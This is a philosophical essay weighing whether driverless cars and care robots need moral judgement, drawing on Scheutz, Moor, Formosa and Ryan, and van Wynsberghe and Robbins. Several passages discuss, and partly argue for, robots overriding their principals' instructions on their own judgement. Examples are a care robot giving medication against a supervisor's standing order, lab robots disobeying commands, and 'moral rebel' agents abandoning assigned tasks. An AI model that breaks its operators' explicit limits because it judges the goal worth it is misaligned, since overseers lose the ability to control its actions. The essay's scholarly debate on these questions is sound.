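# Do driverless cars and care robots need to make moral decisions?

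## What it would mean for a car or a care robot to make a moral decision

Driverless cars carry passengers on public roads, and care robots help look after people who are old, ill or disabled. Both can hurt the people around them, and for about twenty years philosophers and roboticists have disagreed over whether such machines need some capacity to reason about right and wrong. Machine ethics is the field that tries to work out what that capacity would be and how to build it. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) trace the field's name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. They also mention a 2005 symposium that led to an edited volume, *Machine Ethics*, in 2011.

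### Two cases

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes two situations that show what the disagreement is about.

In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car is travelling along a busy street when a boy runs out in front of it after his ball. The car's software calculates that braking will not save him and that the car can miss him only by swerving into a parked car. Someone is sitting in the parked car. The self-driving car will probably kill the boy if it stays on course, or the person in the parked car if it swerves.

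In the other case, a robot looks after a largely immobile person in a private home. It prepares food, feeds the person, tracks medicines and alerts a remote supervisor if the person's health gets worse. It has a general goal of keeping pain low and a standing instruction to consult the supervisor before giving any medication. One morning, the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot repeatedly tries to reach the supervisor but can't because the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the drug would do no harm and that the robot has this information. The robot can either give the drug and break the instruction, or follow the instruction and needlessly leave the person in pain.

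Scheutz asks what a human would do. For the carer he has a partial answer: it would depend on how bad the pain is, how much the carer feels for the patient, and whether the carer is willing to ignore a strict order and able to justify that to the supervisor later. For the driver he thinks the comparison is not a direct one, since a human driver also has his or her own life to protect and the software does not. (His own conclusion is that machines need something like human moral competence.)

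The car has only a moment to decide, and a life is at risk whichever way it goes. The care robot has much more time and only one person to consider, but an instruction presumably meant to protect the patient is now hurting the patient.

### Choices and judgements

In both cases someone's welfare depends on what the machine does, so the machine makes a *morally significant choice*. This is a selection among actions that affects whether someone comes to harm or whether the machine meets a duty, however the machine makes the selection. Suppose the car follows a fixed rule to brake as hard as possible and stay in lane. That rule determines whom the car hits, but the software may represent only a stopping distance and a lane boundary, not harm or the boy's interest in staying alive. If anyone considered the ethics, an engineer did so months earlier, while designing the software.

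*Machine moral judgement* is a stricter standard, which a machine meets when it selects an action by representing moral considerations, such as harm, duty or a person's autonomy, and weighing them in the situation. The care robot would meet it if it weighed the patient's pain against the duty to consult, so that worse pain or a longer outage could change its decision. A robot with an unconditional lock on the medicine drawer would not meet it, even with the same patient.

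So there is little dispute that these machines make morally significant choices. Much simpler machines do too. Scheutz imagines a warehouse delivery robot with a safety feature that makes it stop suddenly when a worker comes close. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and gets a bruise or worse. People disagree about whether machines in such positions also need judgement.

The cases also show two ways of going wrong. The swerving car harms someone by what it does. The robot that follows its instruction does nothing to the patient, so its failure, if it is one, is *neglect of duty*, which means causing harm or doing wrong by failing to notice or act where the role requires it. Scheutz points out that a simple filter on forbidden actions does not prevent this. A robot that checks each action against a list of prohibitions may just stand still, even in situations where that is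 also wrong.

The definition's mention of a role matters because a machine's failure to act is neglect only if somebody has given the machine a job. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which mentions no role, forbids a robot to hurt people, and a further clause forbids it to stand by while they get hurt. The philosopher James Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a robot that followed this clause literally might have to roam the world preventing harm to strangers, or keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. A care robot does have a job, and much of that job is noticing things.

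The line between acting and omitting is harder to draw for the car. If it stays in its lane, it is still driving into the boy at speed, even though staying in lane can look like doing nothing.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

Moor sorts machines by the role ethics plays in their behaviour. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safe or decent behaviour built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks that the money is in the account and pays out the right amount, as an honest clerk would, but it contains no representation of honesty.

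An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and determine what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Asimov's robots, which consult their laws before they act. In 2009 he still called sophisticated real explicit ethical agents futuristic. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example. The scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for instance, reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

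The dispute about cars and care robots depends almost entirely on the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Moor describes explicit agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". This distinction is probably not sharp. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) concedes that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

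*Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, describes a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because that will maximise total happiness and maximising happiness is the right thing to do. Formosa and Ryan class this car as a crude explicit ethical agent and think that engineers could probably build a very simplistic version already. But an engineer could write the same routine as a collision penalty without considering happiness, and the two cars would behave identically in every crash. If the first car's moral reason exists only in the designer's notes, it is hard to see what makes that car an explicit ethical agent and the second an implicit one.

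Formosa and Ryan say that an explicit agent adjusts general principles to fit new situations, whereas an implicit one reacts in ways its programmers fixed. This distinction suggests testing a machine by changing a morally relevant fact that its designers never listed and seeing whether its behaviour changes sensibly. A car that can only count people would pass when the number of people changed but fail for almost any other change. Formosa and Ryan accept that there will be marginal cases, and much real driving software may be among them.

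### Two definitions of an artificial moral agent

Both sides of the debate use the term *artificial moral agent* (AMA) for a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. Definitions differ beyond that, and the differences affect which machines count as AMAs.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to halt commercial development of artificial moral agents (AMAs) until someone gives good reasons for it. They define AMAs as robots capable of autonomous moral reasoning that is meant to go "beyond safety and security decisions". Ethics, on their view, also concerns rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life. They see no reason to call a machine moral, rather than safe, if all it does is keep people from injury.

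Formosa and Ryan, who favour developing AMAs responsibly, quote this definition and then build their own on three criteria that the philosophers Floridi and Sanders proposed for artificial agents generally. The machine takes in information from its environment (interactivity), makes ethical judgements on its own (autonomy), and acts on them in response to complex and novel situations (adaptability). Autonomy here means only that a computer can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without human input at the time. A remote-controlled robot lacks it, as does one that can follow only a single programmed route.

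The definitions can disagree about Scheutz's car, so part of the argument over whether cars should be AMAs is about what the term means. Every option in that case involves bodily injury. On a strict reading of van Wynsberghe and Robbins, software that picks the path with the least expected injury is making a safety decision, however elaborate the calculation, and so the car is not an AMA. Formosa and Ryan count even their head-counting car as an AMA, because they consider its design "ethical and not merely safe". One could reply that choosing *which* of two people to injure is already a question of fairness, in which case the definitions agree. They also agree about the care robot. Its drug is stipulated to be harmless, so safety does not settle the decision, and a robot that weighed the patient's relief against its instruction would be an AMA under either definition.

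An AMA also doesn't need to be good at ethics in general. Formosa and Ryan distinguish machines that handle moral problems in one domain from general-purpose machines that could handle them almost anywhere. They think basic versions of the first kind can be built now, but that the second kind is still a long way off. Whether a car needs moral judgement is therefore a much narrower question than whether a machine could handle the range of moral problems a person can.

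Consciousness is not at issue in most of this debate, which concerns AMAs that are explicit agents without inner lives. Moor compares a robot's ethical decisions to chess. A chess program has no awareness, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethical decisions should need more than that. He treats free will the same way, and suggests that a robot without empathy might still infer what people need from a stored theory of human needs and the behaviour that signals them. Formosa and Ryan set consciousness aside on more practical grounds, because philosophers have not settled whether moral agency requires it, and conscious machines, if they are possible at all, do not appear imminent.

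### Which cars and which robots

"Driverless" has a fairly exact meaning. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, a human drives and must supervise the system. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, the system also brings the car to a stable stop by itself if something goes wrong or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene". Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions. Anyone inside a car running at Level 4 or 5 is a passenger.

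A driverless car is one in which no occupant is expected to take over, which in practice mostly means Level 4. (SAE International's term "driverless operation" also covers a Level 3 car whose standby driver is somewhere else.) From Level 3 upwards, SAE treats avoiding and mitigating crashes as part of the automated system's job, so the software has to respond to the boy and his ball. Remote staff may still advise a driverless car, usually when it requests help.

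SAE's examples of Level 4 include a ride-hailing car that works only inside a marked-out area, and such services are now ordinary in parts of the United States. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles (RTTNews, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*).

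Care robots have no comparable scale, and they vary more. Some do heavy physical work, such as lifting or bathing hospital patients. Some fetch things and help with chores for people who cannot move easily. Others mainly remind people to take medicine or raise an alarm when something seems wrong. Companion robots talk with people who live alone and suggest things to do. A lifting robot can drop someone, while a reminding robot can hardly injure anyone directly but can cause harm by failing to give a reminder or raise an alarm. The categories also overlap. Scheutz describes a robot that its makers intended only as a physical aid, whose owner grows grateful and then attached to it, and gets nothing in return. His robot with the painkillers is an imagined machine that combines most of these jobs.

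### Three positions

Scheutz, Moor, and Formosa and Ryan hold that machines acting unsupervised among people will face situations their designers did not foresee, so the machines must be able to recognise harm or neglect and weigh how to respond. These writers differ over how far to go.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that safe design is enough, because safety features and limits on where a machine may work can deal with its dangers, as they have with lawn mowers and lift doors.

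Others think people should make the moral decisions and remain responsible for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention Johnson and Miller, who want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans", and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who thinks robots should remain their owners' tools.

One can hold this last view without doubting what machines can do. Moor wants explicit ethical agents, but he grants that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, and that she would probably still be justified in wanting to decide for herself.

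## The argument that these machines need moral judgement

The case for giving cars and care robots moral judgement starts from the moments when no person is in a position to decide for them. Its defenders word it differently, but most versions share these steps:

1. Driverless cars and care robots will act without real-time human control in places where they can hurt people, by what they do or by what they fail to do.
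2. Their designers cannot foresee every situation the machines will meet.
3. In some of those situations, every option harms someone, or safety conflicts with another value.
4. In some of these, no human can make the decision in time.
5. So the machine must be able to detect what is morally at stake and weigh it for itself.

A machine that nobody can supervise in time has to do something, but a fixed rule would settle what it does. So step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4 only if a machine that weighs what is at stake in the situation will do better than one that follows the best rule its designers could have written beforehand. Defenders tend to assume this more than they argue for it.

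### How the argument developed

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made an early version of the argument about driverless trains, which were already common at airports and starting to appear on city metros. They imagined a runaway train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether the train's software should take those facts into account. No driverless train of the time could do so.

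They supported step 2 by pointing to how engineers work. Hundreds of people contribute to a complex machine and different companies build its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. They also compared such a machine to a toaster that catches fire. Nobody would blame the toaster, and perhaps nobody should blame a robot that does harm out of ignorance, but that does little to protect the people around the robot. To keep harm low, they argued, the robot has to be aware of the harm it might do and choose its actions accordingly. They called the design of AMAs "necessary and inevitable".

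Anderson and Anderson, who edited the 2011 volume *Machine Ethics*, ask whether people shouldn't at least try to make autonomous systems behave ethically if the systems are coming anyway. In their own work, they argue for giving a machine explicit principles instead of a list of correct responses, because it can apply the principles to new situations and cite them to explain its actions.

Scheutz, writing about a decade after Allen and colleagues, endorses the earlier appeals but for different reasons. He worries less about runaway trains than about everyday decisions, almost any of which he thinks can become morally charged. Some of his examples are deliberately small. A robot vacuum cleaner starts with a cat on it, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off. A doll that cries realistically makes a toddler cry too. These machines have safety features for the situations their designers thought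 of, but they cannot detect that they have done harm, so they can't learn from it.

These examples support step 2 well and step 5 much less. The vacuum cleaner needed only a weight sensor, not the ability to balance the cat's welfare against a clean floor. A general ability to recognise harm would help in cases where nobody thought to fit a sensor, but it is much harder to build.

### Repairing a decision rule

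Scheutz's main argument for step 5 is that engineers cannot get acceptable behaviour by patching an ordinary robot. He imagines a robot with the rule "in situation *S*, do action *A*", where *A* is morally wrong in *S*, and tries one repair after another. He sets aside how the robot would perceive that *S* is morally charged. The repairs are easier to follow using his example of a care robot whose patient is in pain while the supervisor is out of reach, although he does not apply them to that case himself.

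The designer can give the robot a list of actions it must not take. If "give medication without consulting" is on the list, the care robot does not give the painkillers. But it may then do nothing, which can be neglect.

If the designer also forbids inaction, the robot has to do something else, *B*, such as shifting the patient into another position. But *B* may be unacceptable too, since moving someone in severe pain might make the pain worse.

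The robot takes the highest-value action that is applicable in *S* and not on the list of forbidden actions, *ImpAct*. The set of permitted actions is *PermAct(S)* = {*A* : *applicable(A, S)* and *A* ∉ *ImpAct*}. This works as long as the set has at least one member. If giving the drug, moving the patient and waiting are all on the list, the set is empty and the robot has no action to select, so it waits even though waiting is forbidden.

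**Face the case where nothing is permitted.** The designer could tell the robot to fall back on the action with the highest utility, because every option is wrong anyway. But an ordinary robot's utility function probably does not reflect how serious different wrongs are, so the action with the best score may do the most harm. Scheutz also cites Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump utility. On this view some acts, such as killing a person, are never acceptable, and a robot should not trade them off against anything. (Taken strictly, this leaves his self-driving car without an answer, because it will probably kill someone whichever way it goes.)

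**Adding moral values to utility** is a much bigger change, because the designer has to build benefits and harms to people into the utility function. Scheutz finds several problems with it. The robot may lack information about how much harm an action would do, and getting that information may be dangerous. He imagines a military transport vehicle carrying wounded soldiers that is deciding whether to go back for another soldier behind enemy lines. To find out how strong the enemy is, it would have to take a detour that puts the wounded at risk.

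The designer also has to put moral and practical considerations on the same scale. A robot that finds a badly injured person could carry her to hospital, or it could call for help and wait. If carrying her uses enough energy, waiting may get the better score, although intuitively no amount of energy should matter. The designer could give practical considerations less weight when a situation is morally serious. But then the robot has to assess how serious the situation is before it does the calculation, and the moral values were added so that the calculation would do this.

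The robot may also not have enough time to finish the calculation. Designers can compute strategies in advance for a limited domain, but Scheutz thinks this is hopeless in an open world where new situations keep arising. Even a perfect calculation would not settle dilemmas in which people disagree about the right answer.

I think the sequence is convincing up to the fourth repair. A list of prohibitions gives no guidance when every option is prohibited, and a utility function that ignores moral seriousness is a bad fallback. The objections to the fifth repair are less convincing. Scheutz concludes that robots need to reason explicitly with norms, principles and values, as people do when they lack exact figures. But such a robot will also be short of time and information, and people will disagree about its answers too. He does not explain how it would overcome these problems.

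He also doesn't try a simple repair. A designer could rank the forbidden actions by seriousness beforehand and have the robot take the least serious one. If needless agony ranks as more serious than an unauthorised but harmless dose, the care robot gives the drug. Such a ranking would be crude and sometimes wrong. One would have to test whether explicit moral reasoning would be wrong less often.

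### The capacities a robot would need

Scheutz turns his conclusion into a list of open questions for researchers, which he calls a first attempt. Rewritten as capacities, they require a robot to:

- detect that a situation is morally charged, or is a dilemma
- detect that certain actions are not permissible
- use some representation suited to moral reasoning
- detect that all of its possible actions are impermissible
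- choose the best of several impermissible actions
- bring moral values into its calculations of utility
- cope with the computation and knowledge that an informed moral decision takes
- reach an ethically sound decision within a time limit

He also asks how to find out whether people will accept moral robots. He has some evidence from his own laboratory, where people working in teams with robots accepted a robot disobeying a command to serve the team's goal, as long as the robot justified its disobedience.

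The first capacity matters most because the others are useless without it. In the painkiller case, the robot notices the patient's expression and recognises it as pain. A robot that missed this would not notice the dilemma, however well it could reason about one. In 2007, Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common sense and did not work very well in open environments. Language models have probably weakened this objection, but a care robot also has to connect what it knows with what its cameras and microphones pick up.

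### A narrower version

Formosa and Ryan defend a more limited claim. They agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that a toaster can burn someone and still doesn't need moral judgement, so the mere possibility of harm cannot be what creates the need. They suggest that a machine may need to be an AMA in three kinds of case:

- inaction will allow harm, as when someone needs rescuing
- the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a car might in a crash, or a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine to go round
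- safety conflicts with another important value, such as a patient's autonomy when she refuses her medication

Formosa and Ryan add a condition that applies to all three. Handing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. Corti, a system that analyses emergency calls and advises the operator on whether the caller may be at risk of a heart attack, does not meet this condition. A great deal depends on its advice, but a person makes the decision, so they do not count it as an AMA. They think emergency braking is different because there is no time to involve anyone.

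Their example of the first kind of case is a person falling into a river. A robot designed only to be safe might never push you in by accident, but it would not try to save you if you fell in, whereas an artificial moral agent (AMA) would.

The example shows that avoiding harm and preventing harm are different design goals, and that designers need to consider both. I'm less sure that it shows a need for moral judgement. An engineer could give a riverside robot a detector for people in the water and a routine for throwing them a float. The robot would then attempt rescues but still be what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

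Judgement becomes more relevant when a rescue competes with something else. Allen and colleagues ask whether a multipurpose robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its work for its owner, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting. The decision would be harder if the robot were supporting a frail patient when the stranger fell in. So the first kind of case probably requires judgement only when it overlaps with one of the other two, or when the emergency is too unusual for anyone to have written a routine for it.

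Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, examine this conflict between an assigned task and an obligation that arises along the way. They compare an amoral agent, which only pursues its task, with four agents that can depart from it for moral reasons. One of the four maximises outcomes, one enforces norms, and two combine these approaches. One of the combined agents also tries to keep its commitment to the original task. The agents made different trade-offs between rescues, completed tasks and compliance with norms. The two combined agents behaved very differently, although they drew on the same ethical theories. So people could agree that a robot should sometimes drop its work to help someone, and agree on the theory behind this, but still have to decide how much the work should count.

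Formosa and Ryan's account depends heavily on the handover condition. Whether a handover is impossible or too slow depends on networks, staffing and reaction times, but whether it is inappropriate is a moral question. Someone who thinks that people should make nearly all decisions about a patient's care could therefore accept the account and still want very few AMAs in care homes. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that a systematic account of when humans should stay in the loop is still needed.

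### Which steps depend on evidence

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and so is the part of step 3 about how often such situations arise. How plausible they are depends on the machine. Step 1 is already true of robotaxis. Step 4 is very plausible for a car that has only a moment to react. It seems much less plausible for the care robot, whose supervisor is out of reach only because a wireless connection has failed. A backup connection or a second nurse's phone number might put a human back in charge.

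Step 2 is surely true in the sense that nobody can list everything that might happen on a street. But the argument depends on how many of the unlisted events a simple default would handle badly. A car that slows down by default can often handle things it cannot identify. Scheutz does not estimate how often such defaults would fail, or how seriously.

Examples are also a problematic way to support the argument, because once someone has described a dilemma to illustrate step 3, a designer can decide in advance what the machine should do. The painkiller dilemma doesn't arise if the robot's instruction reads "consult the supervisor, but if nobody answers within twenty minutes, you may give a drug from this list". Defenders can reply that the example stands for a type of situation, and that no designer can write an exception for every instance. This seems right to me, but it means that the examples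 don't establish much by themselves. We would also need to know whether serious new cases keep turning up after designers have dealt with the obvious ones.

Formosa and Ryan come closest to defending the missing premise. They imagine a split-second choice between swerving into a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and carrying on, which would kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct. A computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, and they think it is morally better to do so before a life-and-death decision if one can. That may be a good reason to prefer the computer to the human driver. But a driverless car that made no moral judgements would follow a rule, and the people who wrote the rule would have had months to take moral considerations into account.

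### The option of not deploying

Step 1 is worded as a forecast that these machines *will* act unsupervised, but whether they do is a choice. Allen and colleagues write that autonomous systems are coming "whether we like it or not". Scheutz says that, short of prohibiting autonomous robots, the only way to minimise harm is to build morally competent ones, and he dismisses prohibition in a parenthesis as "not realistic".

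In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach considered it a practical necessity to build moral decision-making into autonomous robots. The alternative, he added, was to stop developing such robots for an ever wider range of activities, including weapons and service work. Gudmunsen argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) that as artificial systems become more powerful, people need more powerful ways to control them, and that moral competence in the systems themselves is one such way, though not necessarily the only one.

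A 2025 literature review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reports the criticism that calling artificial moral agents (AMAs) inevitable is technologically deterministic, because it treats technology as if it followed its own course and overlooks governance, public resistance and culture. Reiter and colleagues conclude that the future of AMAs depends on social and regulatory choices as well as feasibility. Of the ten recent papers they reviewed, they found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly advocates developing AMAs, while two oppose it and seven are neutral. A single reviewer selected the papers and prioritised philosophical work over technical work, so these counts are a poor guide to what roboticists think.

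Formosa and Ryan base their case on the harm of doing without the machines, rather than on the machines' inevitability, which they agree is not a reason in favour of anything. They argue that driverless cars could save thousands of lives a year, and that confining the cars to special zones would leave everyone else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous.

With this option included, the conclusion becomes conditional. If people want unsupervised machines in places where steps 2 to 4 hold, the machines may need moral judgement. Deciding against unsupervised cars in those places would mean losing a safety benefit, assuming the cars do turn out to be safer than human drivers, and in some American cities it would mean withdrawing a service that people already use. Care robots are much less established. A care home can decline to leave one alone with a patient, although this is harder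 if nobody else is available to do the work.

### From needed to possible

The five steps could all be correct even if nobody can build machines with adequate moral judgement, just as a patient can need a drug that doesn't exist. In that case, steps 1 to 4 become an argument for more supervision or fewer machines. Allen and colleagues accept this, and say that if there are clear limits to developing or managing artificial moral agents, people should turn away from "a false reliance on autonomous systems" and intervene more in the decisions of computers and robots.

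Moor calls it an open empirical question whether robots can acquire ethical knowledge. He suggests gathering evidence for one area of decisions at a time, by comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements and, preferably, by also assessing its justifications. He expects a robot could do well in some situations and badly in others, so evidence that it plans meals well would not show that it can be trusted with painkillers.

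Formosa and Ryan are more optimistic. They point out that people also struggled to write down how an expert plays the board game Go, and machines became experts at it anyway. I don't think this analogy supports their case much. Every game of Go has a winner, so a program can play huge numbers of games and find out which moves work. Allen and colleagues note that moral behaviour has no clear task specification, and the care robot gets no final score showing whether it was right to give the drug. Formosa and Ryan also argue that many experts expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task humans can, and that this seems to include moral agency. But a machine that can reason about ethics may still do it unreliably, and reliability is what matters most in a machine that works alone with patients.

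Gudmunsen holds that artificial agents can be moral agents in principle, but that none were as of 2023. His standard is stricter than the usual definition of an artificial moral agent because he requires a moral agent to be responsible for its actions. A car could fail to meet this standard and still weigh risks to people well enough to be useful. There is also little evidence for more modest systems. Reiter and colleagues note that developers have generally tested prototypes in controlled environments, where unexpected dilemmas do not come up.

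Newer work still relies on the argument from need. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points to Waymo's cars and to humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus as signs that autonomous machines are getting closer to everyday life. It aims to build moral reasons into reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine learns by trial and reward. It also concedes that engineers cannot simply program in a settled doctrine, because no ethical theory is widely accepted. Formosa and Ryan answer this kind of worry by pointing out that people make moral decisions all the time without agreeing on a theory. But a manufacturer that installs a disputed principle in every car affects far more people than one person who acts on it.

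*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) responds to moral disagreement differently, by proposing a framework that people can use to challenge the moral decisions of AMAs. Designers then don't have to get everything right at the start. The framework suits care robots better than cars. A patient's family could object to how the robot handled the patient's pain one morning and have it behave differently the next, whereas nobody can contest a car's decision to swerve until after the crash.

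## The argument that safe design is enough

People have long made dangerous machines safer without giving them a sense of right and wrong, and some philosophers see no reason to treat cars and care robots differently. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the fullest case for this view. They examine the reasons machine ethicists have offered for building artificial moral agents (AMAs), such as preventing harm, coping with complexity and earning public trust, and find none of them good enough. They want to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who proposes to put moral reasoning into a product has to show what the product gains from it. They don't try to prove that AMAs are impossible.

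### Moral situations and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people and could hurt one of them. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Similarly, lives depend on a heart monitor in an intensive care ward, although it does no moral reasoning.

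Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main example is Corti, which analyzes an emergency caller's speech and breathing for signs of heart attack risk. Lives are at stake, but the operator decides what to do and so has the moral role. They use this example against the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable. Robots will certainly enter hospitals, but people can still choose whether to give them moral roles. If people choose not to, the robots are like the microwaves and coffee machines that hospitals already have, and machine ethicists have nothing to add.

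This is a good argument against inevitability, but its implications for a machine that works alone are less clear. A therapy dog usually visits with a handler, and Corti reports to an operator, so in both cases a person is there to make the moral decisions.

Fabio Fossa argues this point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in which eight authors answer the critique separately and often disagree. He thinks that if a human needs moral agency to do a task, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role. Corti does only part of a job, so it has no such role, but a fully automated emergency service would have one. Driving also needs moral agency, in his view, and people can't react fast enough to step in. That leaves three options: banning driverless cars, building them with no moral sensitivity, or building them with some.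 Fossa prefers the last.

His test probably shows less than he wants. Moor's cash machine took over a whole task from honest clerks, but it is still only an implicit ethical agent. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, makes a similar point about Corti. He thinks its shortcoming is that it can't yet judge the facts reliably enough. If it could, it might send ambulances on its own and still need no ethical reasoning, because few moral rules bear on that decision and designers could build them in. He thinks the same of today's healthcare robots, which can respond to a patient's needs by following rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x".

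So if a company automates a task that raises moral issues, either the designer has to handle them in advance or the machine has to handle them on the spot. Fossa's test doesn't determine which.

### Guards, sensors and limits on use

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the idea that a machine needs moral reasoning just because it could harm someone. They think Scheutz is committed to this idea because he holds that almost any everyday decision can become morally charged. Industrial robots have injured and killed workers, so on this principle they would all have to become AMAs. Harm can also be non-physical. If hackers or companies get personal data from a device in someone's home, the owner may be blackmailed, stalked or refused a mortgage. Televisions, fridges and kettles would then need moral reasoning too, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins call untenable.

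Ben Byford isn't much troubled by this conclusion. He says connected devices usually share a hub, and an AMA could run there if one were needed. But most defenders of AMAs can accept the objection, as Formosa and Ryan do for toasters. It refutes the claim that any machine that could cause harm needs moral reasoning, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without moral reasoning when it has to choose between several harmful actions.

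The positive half of the case is that people have handled dangerous tools either by designing safety features or by limiting where anyone may use them. A lift door has a sensor that stops it closing on people, a lawn mower has a guard over its blades, and a cooker has a light to warn that the hob is hot. People don't normally light barbecues indoors or take chainsaws into nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins remark that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the solution to a safety problem.

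These examples are easy because each hazard has one response that is right nearly every time. A lift door that reopens whenever something blocks it wastes a few seconds at worst, so its designer doesn't need to know who is in the doorway or why. But a care robot that stops whenever it is in doubt may leave someone lying on the floor. Sometimes the right action involves a little harm. Anderson and Anderson, in their part of the joint reply, imagine a robot that looks after a young child and pushes him over to stop him from running in front of a speeding car. A safety feature that kept the robot from ever knocking a child down would also prevent this rescue.

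Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe machines and moral machines a false dichotomy. They want machines to be both safe and capable, and they agree that safer cars will face fewer hard choices. But engineering can't remove every case in which a machine can protect only one of two people, and aiming for safety doesn't determine which person to protect. Someone must therefore make a moral choice about such cases, but that could still be the designer who writes the rule rather than the machine.

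Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves give a better example of how safe design can go wrong. A couple are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the story to show how hard it would be for a machine to tell good uses from bad ones. Yet a breathalyser lock is an ordinary safety feature with no moral reasoning in it, and it traps her because nobody planned for her case. Formosa and Ryan ask whether this is better than a machine that could at least try to judge what to do.

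Another possibility is an emergency override that starts the engine and records each use. That would leave the decision with the woman. It would also let some drunk drivers onto the road, so the designer would have to decide whether the protection was worth the risk.

### Choices that people make beforehand

Etzioni and Etzioni, a sociologist and a computer scientist, defend this reliance on people in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argue that cars have no moral agency, and that the word "autonomous" misleads people about how to keep such machines ethical. A significant part of the problem, they say, requires only the kind of ethical choices that people have made for millennia, through the law and through personal decisions where the law leaves them free. They conclude that there is little need to teach machines ethics, even if it could be done. They also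 call it a "grievous error" to build the subject around trolley problems, such as the runaway train dilemma that Allen and colleagues posed.

Their claim is plausible for a significant part of the problem, but it doesn't cover all of it. Legislators have already decided how fast cars may go and who has right of way, and a manufacturer can build those decisions into the car. Rosas takes a similar view of crash dilemmas. Because people disagree about the right answer, he thinks the law should constrain how the car responds and the car should reason only about the facts. One attraction of this approach is that every manufacturer would have to follow the same rules, and voters could get them changed. But it works only where the law has a sensible answer, and a speed limit doesn't settle whether a car may go faster to get a dying passenger to hospital.

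Deciding in advance also doesn't make the disagreement go away. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. They point out that not everyone would think this was correct, and they count that against the idea that machines could be better than people at moral reasoning. But a designer who writes a fixed rule for the cliff has the same problem. Other people can inspect the rule and object before a crash, though whoever wrote it knew less about the particular situation than the car's sensors may pick up.

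### Envelopment

Limiting where people may use a chainsaw sounds simple. *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) works out what such a limit would mean for a machine run by AI. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the idea to explain that some robots succeed because engineers have built surroundings to suit the robots' limited abilities.

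His example is the dishwasher. A humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would have to avoid scrubbing a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush, and it might mistake a tablet computer for a plate. It could also hurt people in the kitchen. A dishwasher avoids these problems by washing the dishes in a closed box.

Floridi uses envelopment to explain when robots work well, and Robbins makes it a condition for AI-powered machines to be acceptable. To envelop a machine, people need to know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, but they don't always need to know how it reaches its decisions. For example, nobody can say exactly why a program classifies a mole as malignant, but the program takes only pictures of moles and gives only one of two answers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the same point about AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its designers may not know its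 next move, but this doesn't matter because it can only play Go.

Robbins admits that cars are much harder to envelop. Sensors in the road would alert the car to a stop sign even if mud or fog hid it. Pedestrians and cyclists would have to stay off the road, every car would have to be driverless, and no car could leave the zone. He also accepts that an envelope may itself be unethical. People who couldn't afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads while the money went into machine-readable ones. He thinks this is a reason to work out the envelope before releasing the machine, so that society can decide that it isn't worth having.

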